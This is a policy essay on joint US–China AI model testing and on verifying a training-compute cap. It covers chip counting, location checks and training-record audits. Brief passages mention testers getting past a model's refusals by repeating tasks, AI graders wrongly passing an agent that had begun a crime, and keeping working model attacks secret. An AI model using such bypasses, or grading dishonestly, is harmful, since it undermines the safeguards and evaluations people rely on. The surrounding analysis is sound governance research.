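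The totals leave out useful information, because both teams ran the same tasks. Suppose both solved 18 tasks, only the Americans solved another six, and only the Chinese solved another 22. If only chance separated the teams, the 28 tasks that just one team solved should split about evenly, with a standard error of √28 ≈ 5.3 for the difference between the two counts. The actual difference is 16, or three standard errors. Exchanging results task by task makes the evidence stronger and shows the teams which tasks to examine.

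Near-duplicate tasks have the opposite effect. If the 200 tasks were 40 groups of five, and each model either passed or failed all five tasks in a group, the original gap would be only about one standard error.

| What to compare | Question | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Did both use the same weights and compression? | CAISI tested a compressed GLM-5.2, as Z.ai seems to offer it |
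| Prompt | Did both ask for answers in the same form? | GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's own prompt |
| Attempts | Does one success in several tries count? | At 12% per try, two tries could give up to 23% |
| Refusals | Did testers repeat a task after a refusal? | UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals this way |
| Environment | Did every file and tool work? | In one task, a wrong file name spoiled four of ten attempts, Seah and colleagues found |
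| Limits | Did both allow the same time, tokens and tools? | A low limit can hide ability |
| Grading | Who graded, and did partial success count? | Some AI graders passed an agent that had begun a crime but not finished it |

The quickest next step is to exchange transcripts of the runs, if they are safe to share. If the Chinese graders count 36 successes in the American transcripts instead of 24, grading would explain 12 of the 16 extra successes. If they also count 24, each laboratory should rerun the disputed tasks with the other's settings, changing one setting at a time and making at least five attempts per task, since some results will change by luck.

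Results may differ even when the settings are identical. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the browser flaws. Two weeks later, it published a joint report with UK AISI that put the score at 24%, without explaining the difference.

### Dangerous questions and successful attacks

Some test questions are themselves dangerous, because a good question about a weapon reveals which step is hard. Substitute tasks avoid this by testing the same skill on a harmless subject. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, asks models to find errors in biological laboratory procedures. If the procedures are ordinary ones, this task tests, without mentioning weapons, a skill that someone building one would need.

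Scores on a substitute task may not predict scores on the real one, so each country should privately test several models on both and tell the other only how closely the scores agree. Substitute tasks also measure only a model's ability, not its safeguards, because they contain nothing it should refuse.

For questions that have to stay secret, a team can use a sealed set. It relies on a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and in practice nobody can work out the file from the string. An American team could proceed as follows:

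1. Write 500 questions, add a long random number to each and calculate a fingerprint for each one. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a question and checking the guess.
2. Publish the 500 fingerprints before the test.
3. Run the test and report the result.
4. Let the Chinese team choose 30 questions at random, reveal them with their random numbers, and let that team recalculate the fingerprints.

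If a tenth of the questions were worthless, the chance that the 30 would include none of them is about 4%. The check shows that the revealed questions existed before the test and that nobody changed them afterwards, but not that the team asked them or reported the answers honestly. Publishing fingerprints of the test logs would help with later disputes, though a dishonest team could still invent a log.

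The team has to replace any questions it reveals, because developers could train on them. It should keep weapons questions in a separate set that the other side never sees. An expert whom both governments trust could inspect them instead.

Summary results are often enough for the other side. CAISI published how often GLM-5.2 answered its private biology questions, and in how much detail, without publishing the questions. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer counted the same as a dangerous one. A summary should state limits like this. It should also avoid very narrow categories, because a separate score for one laboratory step would reveal that the step matters. The two sides could agree to report only categories with at least 20 questions.

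The two governments need to agree on how to handle successful attacks before the test begins. With a closed model, the testers can tell the developer first, wait for a fix and then describe the general type of attack to the other government. With an open-weight model, no fix will reach existing copies, so the details should stay secret for as long as the model is in use. Testers may also be tempted to keep a working attack for their own government's hackers, and the other government would have no reliable way to find out.

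## Writing a rule that can be checked and finding the hardware

Joint tests cover only the models each side chooses to present. An agreement to limit AI development would also have to cover models a government might prefer to hide. Neither government has proposed such a limit, but technical experts could work out in advance which limits they would be able to check. They should begin with the wording of the rule, because it determines what inspectors must look for.

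### Five possible rules

The table lists five rules that negotiators might consider, the traces a breach of each would leave, and how long the other side would have to notice the breach.

| Rule | What a breach leaves behind | When the other side must notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Thousands of busy chips, their power use and cooling, purchase records, staff | Before the run ends, often within about three months |
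| Pause on frontier training | The same traces, at chips that should be idle or only answering users | Within weeks, before the rival gains a lead |
| Ban on a dangerous use | Little beforehand; afterwards damage, logs and insiders' accounts | Before the first use |
| Duty to test before release | A released model with no test report, or with different weights from the tested ones | Before release if the weights will be public, otherwise within days |
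| Duty to secure weights | Sometimes nothing; perhaps access logs, or a copy running elsewhere | Before a theft, because nobody can undo one |

A cap on training compute is the rule most closely tied to physical evidence, but that evidence does not last. Once a run ends, the chips can go back to ordinary work, and the finished weights fit on a few disks. One inspection a year, on a random day, has about a one-in-four chance of falling within a 90-day run. Even with quarterly inspections, an operator who knew the dates could just fit the whole run between two visits.

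A pause is a very low cap with a time limit. It is easier to check in one respect, because there are no permitted large runs that could conceal a secret one. It also needs terms for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest precedent. START lasted 15 years and let a party leave with six months' notice. If an AI pause copied that notice period, a government with its chips ready could finish a 90-day run nine months after announcing its withdrawal, which is how long the other side would have to respond.

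Bans on dangerous uses are the hardest to check. A cyberattack may need only a few rented servers. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding would require a human to approve military operations, and counting chips would not show whether that had happened. Such a ban can still be worth having as a public promise, but neither side should describe it as verified.

Because release is a public event, a missing test is fairly easy to notice. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested, and if the released weights are public, anyone can check that they match it. The larger gap is that a rule about release doesn't cover models a company only uses internally. Negotiators could write "before use" instead of "before release", but outsiders would be much less likely to notice a breach.

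A rule that requires securing model weights is awkward to verify because the government asking to inspect the protections may be the one most capable of stealing the weights. An independent auditor could check the protections without describing them to the other side. This rule also needs less checking than the others because each government already wants to keep its companies' closed models from the other government.

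A cap needs the most careful drafting. One version might read: "Neither country will allow anyone under its control to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, counting every stage of training at every site, including on chips rented abroad." Without the words "every stage", a developer could divide one run into several permitted ones. The text should also define how to count operations in different number formats, since many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

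### Three ways to classify the checks

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by how much cooperation they need:

- Five need none: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- Three need access: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- Two need changes to the hardware: chips that report their location, and chips that report forbidden uses.

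They also name a way to evade each method, such as building sites underground, using shell companies, doctoring logs or faking locations. They propose combining several methods so that one covers the gaps in another. They call their list a first step and did not test how well any combination would work.

A second classification, in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), starts from the claim a country wants to prove. The paper examines three: where the AI chips are, that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and that an evaluation used the right model. Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a government with plenty of money and skill. Most of the technical methods they describe would need years of development, but they think physical inspections could often replace them if governments allowed inspectors in.

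In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) take different kinds of agreement and judge how well states could verify each one today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
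| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to govern that work too. If conditions turn out better than this, verification should be easier. The five-year estimate still depends on both governments paying for the equipment and letting each other inspect it, which neither has offered to do.

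A delegation can use the three classifications in turn to ask whether the agreement can be checked at all, which claims each side must prove, and which methods could prove them at a level of access both would accept. For a compute cap, the first claim to prove is where the chips are. The studies point in the same direction, which is weaker support than it looks because the people who worked on them overlap. Aaron Scher co-wrote two of them and the draft treaty below, and Peter Barnett worked on the third and the treaty.

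### The MIRI draft agreement

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

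These limits are so low that the treaty would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About 320 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could reach the limit in 90 days. They would fit in one room, so inspectors could not rely on spotting large buildings.

The draft therefore prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

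Verification would then proceed as follows:

1. Governments find existing chips through supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.
2. They move the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors have continuing physical access.
3. They follow new chips from the factory to those facilities.
4. They check that the chips do only permitted work.

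The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or undermines verification. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But someone can develop a prohibited idea with only a notebook, and an interview is weak evidence that they haven't, so this part of the treaty would be much harder to enforce than the chip count.

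Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The draft is useful to American and Chinese experts even if they reject its aim, because it shows how much access a low cap requires. A cap a thousand times higher would let them ignore most small computer rooms.

### What later work has changed

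The main change since these studies is a clearer view that finding hidden chips is the part of verification that fails first. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and divided the task into three problems: watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. The proposals mostly focused on known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the first two problems stay solvable as a cap gets lower, since inspectors can cut the power to a known site and only a few companies make the key parts of advanced chips. Hidden sites, however, get harder to find as they shrink.

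They conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above roughly 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to conceal them. If a government tries to hide its data centres, they cannot rule out undetected sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10 MW figure comes from a single program for classifying satellite images, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

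*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers hidden data centres more likely to be underground or disguised as factories than under the sea. It examines a submerged cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 150 MW. Power and cooling would be manageable, and sensors would probably not notice the heat at the surface. Maintenance is the obstacle, because staff have to replace and reconnect parts by hand throughout a large run. Ships laying the power cable would also attract attention.

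Known sites have become somewhat easier to police. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training at a site whose operator claims it only answers users. But inspectors must find a site before they can install a meter there.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow, while several small sites can act as one large one. Inspectors would establish how many chips a country has, add new deliveries, subtract scrapped chips and compare the total with the chips they can see.

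Suppose sales records show that a country has received a million chips. Inspectors count 930,000 at declared sites, and documents account for 30,000 in transit and 20,000 scrapped, which leaves 20,000 missing. If each missing chip ran for a year at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of a 10²⁷ cap. It would take about 79,000 missing chips, almost 8% of the million, to reach the cap in a year, so an annual count is useful as long as its error is smaller than that. For MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, the error would have to be under 79 chips.

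Counts that do not add up are normal in nuclear inspection too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whose framework is adapted from that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), notes that the agency sometimes responds by recounting everything at a facility, which is slow and expensive. An AI agreement should specify in advance how large a gap triggers a recount and who pays for it.

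**Sales and customs records** give the starting number. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are somewhere in China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Further work would probably trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. The facilities that Epoch has identified hold only 15% of all the chips, although Epoch looked only for large facilities.

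Records get worse with every resale. A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Secret tracking can catch a smuggler, but the two sides could hardly base an agreement on it.

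**Serial numbers.** Inspectors at a declared site can compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with a register. If 1% of the chips at the site are missing or have false numbers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A number that appears at two sites is a sign of cheating. Wasil and colleagues point to the numbered seals that the IAEA uses on nuclear material, which show whether anyone has opened a container. Similar seals on server racks would save inspectors from recounting chips that nobody has touched.

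**Power use.** Dividing a site's electricity consumption by the power per chip gives the largest number of chips it could be running. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server's other power use, a 45-megawatt (MW) site could run about 32,000. Data centres use power day and night, which distinguishes them from most offices but not from aluminium smelters or cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A government could also build a data centre inside a power station, where its electricity would never cross the public grid.

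The best clue in satellite images is cooling equipment that is too big for the building. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres and may have a row of cooling towers beside it. Only 3% of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have cooling towers. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

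**Human sources.** A large run needs many people, and some of them may talk. Teague and colleagues recount that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during a 54-day run on 16,384 H100s. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 320,000 would stop about every ten minutes, so technicians would be on site all the time. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Money may not be enough for someone who risks prison by revealing a state secret. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person, so that a government cannot just prevent its employees from making contact.

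### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. In a ping-based check, a trusted server measures how long the chip takes to answer:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature and the time.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the chip's answer arrives after one millisecond, the signal can have travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 100 km away. It is usually closer than that, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. A cheater can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

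For example, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km. It cannot be in China, because even Hainan, the southernmost province, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply would take about 20 milliseconds. Near a border, inspectors need a server much closer to the chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from an American think tank, judged the method hard to fake and precise enough for export controls, though far less precise than satellite navigation. It recommended combining the checks with a central register of chips.

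The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another machine near the server could then respond in the chip's place. A chip that stays offline doesn't respond, so an agreement would have to treat a prolonged lack of response as a reason for an inspection, even though many unresponsive chips will be broken or in storage.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed five types of check: physical inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They found that only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips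 per dollar than ping-based geolocation. Feldgoise says the ping-based method has serious limitations, however, and he still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious weakness for export controls. A compute cap depends less on the user's identity because it applies to the total amount of computation, but it still requires each site to record who rented which chips.

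Chinese officials would also object that a security feature in the chip might have a hidden second purpose. Harack and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, so it is extremely hard to prove that the feature has no such purpose. A separate, simple device beside the chip would be easier for both sides to inspect, and they could build it together.

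### American rules on chip location and remote access

The United States does not yet require location verification for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which Congress has been considering since May 2025, would change that. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips that reveals illegal diversion. Ping-based checks would qualify, but so would periodic inspections. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, which would give a smuggler time to move the chips. A treaty that required only "periodic" inspections would have the same problem.

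The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster supports the bill, and Nvidia did not put this in writing.

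The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence act. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed. One of the other bills would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Beijing had already condemned the plan in July, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

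The November export restrictions are already in force. They cover the use of American chips over the internet, which location checks cannot prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

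The same rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date.

The restrictions will produce useful records, because chip exporters and data centres must now investigate who owns and controls their customers. But they are a poor substitute for an agreed count, because they cover other countries' access to American technology, whereas China would also want to know how many chips the United States has at home. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security has very few people to enforce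 the restrictions.

### A worked example: a run of 10²⁷ FLOP

Suppose a government wants to break the 10²⁷ cap in secret, using chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The work would take

10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds.

Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the government needs about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kW each, they draw about 450 MW.

The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in the United States, with an estimated 946 MW for its computers (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, September 2026). The forbidden run would need slightly less than half of that power. If Colossus 2 were filled with the chips in this example, it could finish the run in about six weeks, and newer chips would be faster for the same power. A site of this size can be found without satellites, but inspectors would still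 have to establish what it was being used for.

A government that wanted to avoid attention would split the run:

| Sites | Chips per site | Power per site | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320,000 | 450 MW | One of the largest data centres in the world |
| 10 | 32,000 | 45 MW | Large cooling plant, but many ordinary data centres have one |
| 50 | 6,400 | 9 MW | Just below the size that satellite images reliably reveal |
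| 450 | 710 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital |

Ten sites would still be visible to satellites, unless they were underground or inside factories, but they would no longer be unusual. An older estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, and it probably misses many in China. Analysts would have to compare each one with a list of declared sites.

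Splitting the run also gives the other side more chances to find a site. If each hidden site independently has a 30% chance of being discovered during the run, the probability of finding at least one of the ten is 97%, but the probability of finding five or more is only 15%. Finding a single site would prove very little about whether the cap was broken, because its 32,000 chips alone would need almost two and a half years to perform 10²⁷ operations. The government could say that the site was an ordinary data centre that its owner had forgotten to register.

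The agreement should therefore make concealment itself a breach. If both countries must declare every site above 5 MW, for instance, an undeclared 45 MW site is a violation whatever its chips were doing, and the other side would not have to reconstruct the whole run to prove it. This is probably the most useful lesson for a negotiator from the example, and the rule would add only one sentence to the text.

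### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which exceeds the 320,000 in the example. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, and the estimate is very uncertain because investigators know only about the schemes they have uncovered. Still, a register that began with today's legal sales would miss enough hardware for the entire run.

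An amnesty might ease Beijing's worry that a count would expose illegal imports. The two governments could agree not to use chip declarations to prosecute or sanction companies. American officials who have spent years pursuing smugglers would dislike the idea.

No American company has a record of Chinese-made chips, and no American law can require a location check in them. Their share is likely to grow. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that allowing H200 sales did not seem to be weakening China's drive to replace American technology. Counting these chips would have to start at Chinese factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. This would put an upper limit on how many chips a country could hide, though actual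 output would usually be lower because few factories run at full capacity without faults.

If a domestic chip sustained only half as many operations, the example would require 640,000 chips. At the same power per chip, they would draw 900 MW, which is harder to conceal. China is unlikely to open its chip factories unless the United States arranges similar access to the factories that supply Nvidia, the most important of which are in Taiwan.

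### Falling costs and heavier use

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate to the example, with the same chips and a 90-day run.

| Years after the agreement | FLOP for the same capability | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
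| 0 | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 107,000 | 150 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 | 50 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 17 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 6 MW |

A fixed cap would be 81 times too high after four years. Lowering it every year would keep the dangerous run illegal, but by the fourth year the run would fit in one building drawing less than 10 MW, too little for satellites to find reliably. Progress also comes in jumps: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculation needed by about as much as two years of usual progress. Chatham House similarly argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that algorithmic progress, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

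The proposed remedies all have drawbacks. MIRI would restrict the research itself, which is the most intrusive option. An agreement could instead expire after two or three years unless both sides renewed it with a new cap. Experts could meet every six months to compare what the latest models took to train, but companies treat those figures as secret.

A training cap has even less effect if progress comes from running models for longer. A developer could stay under 10²⁷, then let the finished model think about each problem for hours, or run 100,000 copies of it as research assistants. Neither is training, so the cap would not apply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty mainly prevents training, and that once a dangerous system exists, governments would need more invasive controls on its use.

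The boundary between training and ordinary use is also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so much of the computation consists of running the model. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first stage of training and 9 × 10²⁶ for such attempts, the total would be 20% above the cap. A company that counted the attempts as ordinary use would report only 3 × 10²⁶. The text should state that computation counts as training whenever its results change the model's weights or go into another model's training data.

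To cover use that never feeds back into training, negotiators could limit the computing power a site or company may have. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap processing speed, one at 10¹⁹ operations a second (about 10,000 H100s at full speed) and the other at 10²⁰ (about 100,000). Such a limit is easier to check than a training cap because inspectors only have to count the chips. But today's largest data centres already exceed both limits, and the same chips serve hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

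## Checking what the hardware was used for

After a data centre is registered, inspectors have to find out what its chips have been used for. Suppose China declares a site with 320,000 chips, enough to break a cap of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and the owner says they are used only to answer users' questions. American inspectors could check this by copying everything on the servers, but no owner in either country would allow that, because the inspectors would also get the model weights, the training data and the users' conversations. Inspectors therefore need a way to find out whether the site followed the rule while learning as little else as possible.

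The owner of a declared site can cheat by failing to report a job or by misdescribing it, for example by reporting only the first third of a long training run. Inspectors can catch a false description by repeating part of the declared work. To catch an unreported job, they have to measure something hard to fake, such as the current the chips draw.

### Shavit's scheme

The scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed for checking training runs underlies much of the later research. It has five steps:

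1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it briefly and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The copy goes into the owner's storage, and the chip keeps a digital fingerprint of it.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run: the data in the order used, the settings, the random starting numbers and a series of saved weights, called checkpoints. Inspectors receive only fingerprints of this record.
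3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. An owner who does not want inspectors in the building can send the chips to a neutral site.
4. For each fingerprint, the owner has to produce a training record that leads to those weights. Inspectors choose a few segments of the record at random, re-run them from one checkpoint to the next, and see whether they arrive at roughly the same weights.
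5. If the record is genuine, a program works out from it how much compute the run used and reports whether that was under the cap.

The last two steps happen in what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The raw record never leaves the cluster.

The scheme works because one chip's share of the weights is millions or billions of numbers, and it should be very hard to invent a different run that ends on the same ones. It needs extra rules against some tricks. For example, an owner could report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers that a public method generates from a short seed, so that inspectors can recompute them.

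If a fingerprint was recorded before a run passed the limit, it does not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped the run at that point. In Shavit's calculations, detection is therefore guaranteed only for runs of at least twice the limit. To catch a run of 10²⁷ operations, inspectors would have to start investigating at about 5 × 10²⁶.

The scheme also depends on hardware that many existing chips lack. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that logging weights on the chip was one to five years away. These chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no simple way for a chip to identify the training jobs that need logging. Some chips would have to be exempt at first, so the guarantee would not cover them.

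### Proving which data went into a model

Step 4 is the hardest part, because re-running everything would cost as much as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make it cheaper. They call the goal "proof of training data": the owner has to convince an inspector that a particular set of data, in a particular order, produced the finished weights. They combine three tests:

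- **Memory.** A model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and the effect then fades. If the owner claims that a batch of documents came just before checkpoint 40, the model's advantage on those documents should jump at checkpoint 40. Inspectors can test this on a small sample from every segment.
- **A fixed start and order.** The owner commits to the random seed and the order of the data before training, so nobody can choose them later to make a false record fit.
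- **Re-running.** Inspectors repeat only the segments that look suspicious, plus a few random ones.

In experiments on small language models such as GPT-2, these tests caught all the known attacks on earlier methods of this kind and added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the tests would catch every future attack, and they assumed that the inspector could see the raw data. The tests would probably also miss a lie about a handful of documents, which would be a serious problem for a ban on training with certain weapons data but hardly matters for a compute cap.

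### Why two honest runs differ

Even an honest owner's record usually won't match exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. A machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add enormous quantities of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how software divides the work. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so tiny differences grow.

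Inspectors therefore have to allow for some error, which they can measure as

error = distance between the re-run weights and the reported weights / distance the weights moved during the segment.

If the weights moved by 10 units and the re-run ended 0.2 units from the reported result, the error is 2%. The two sides have to agree on a tolerance, since one that is too strict leads to accusations against honest owners and one that is too loose gives a cheater room to alter the training. Re-running short segments of the training helps because the results have less time to diverge.

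Better software can remove much of the problem. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that programs that always add numbers in the same order give identical answers, provided the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. Inspectors can then demand an exact match. DeepSeek released software of this kind with its V4 model in 2026, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), so American and Chinese experts could start from public Chinese code. But it won't give exact matches between an Nvidia chip and a Huawei one, so a check that uses both would still need a tolerance.

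Two 2026 systems make training records easier to keep and check. One of the systems, *SciCheck*, reduces the number of checkpoints the owner has to store, since each can take up terabytes. The owner first publishes a fingerprint of the latest batch of checkpoints. A random draw then selects the ones the checker will examine, and the owner keeps those and deletes the rest.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the other system, which fingerprints the weights at every training step and repeats a few randomly chosen steps. On models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. It was designed to stop researchers from misreporting their results, and the practical version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's computer that the trainer supposedly cannot alter. A government with skilled hackers might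 well be able to alter it, so a treaty would need stronger protection.

### How many chips to check

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. The calculation is the same as for failed attacks in a red-teaming test. If 1% of the declared chips are in breach, the chance that 299 random checks find at least one of them is

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95.

This number depends on the share of chips in breach and barely on how many chips the country has. The table shows the effect of that share for a country with a million chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

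| Share of chips in breach | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | What those chips could do in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations |
| 1% | 299 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

For a cap of 10²⁷, 299 checks a year would be plenty, because 1% of the chips would need about eight years to reach it. Inspectors would need about 37,000 checks to enforce the MIRI treaty's cap of 10²⁴, because about 80 chips could break it in a year. A lower cap is therefore harder to enforce, even when every chip is registered.

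The calculation assumes that a check always reveals a breach. In Shavit's scheme, a chip that saves a fingerprint every ten days on average has about a 5% chance of saving none in a month, which raises the number of checks needed from 299 to 314. Checks can also produce false alarms. If faults make one compliant chip in 1,000 fail, 299 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The agreement should therefore require a second, more careful test before either side accuses the other.

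Neither side should be able to influence which chips are drawn. Each side can choose a secret number and publish a cryptographic hash of it. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and a program combines them to select the chips.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor ten million chips worldwide. Together they would have a 90% chance of detecting any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

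Sampling cannot detect the use of undeclared chips. If a government registers 950,000 chips and secretly trains on another 50,000, inspectors could check every chip on the list without finding a breach, because the 50,000 are not on it. Only the chip count and the search for hidden sites can reveal them.

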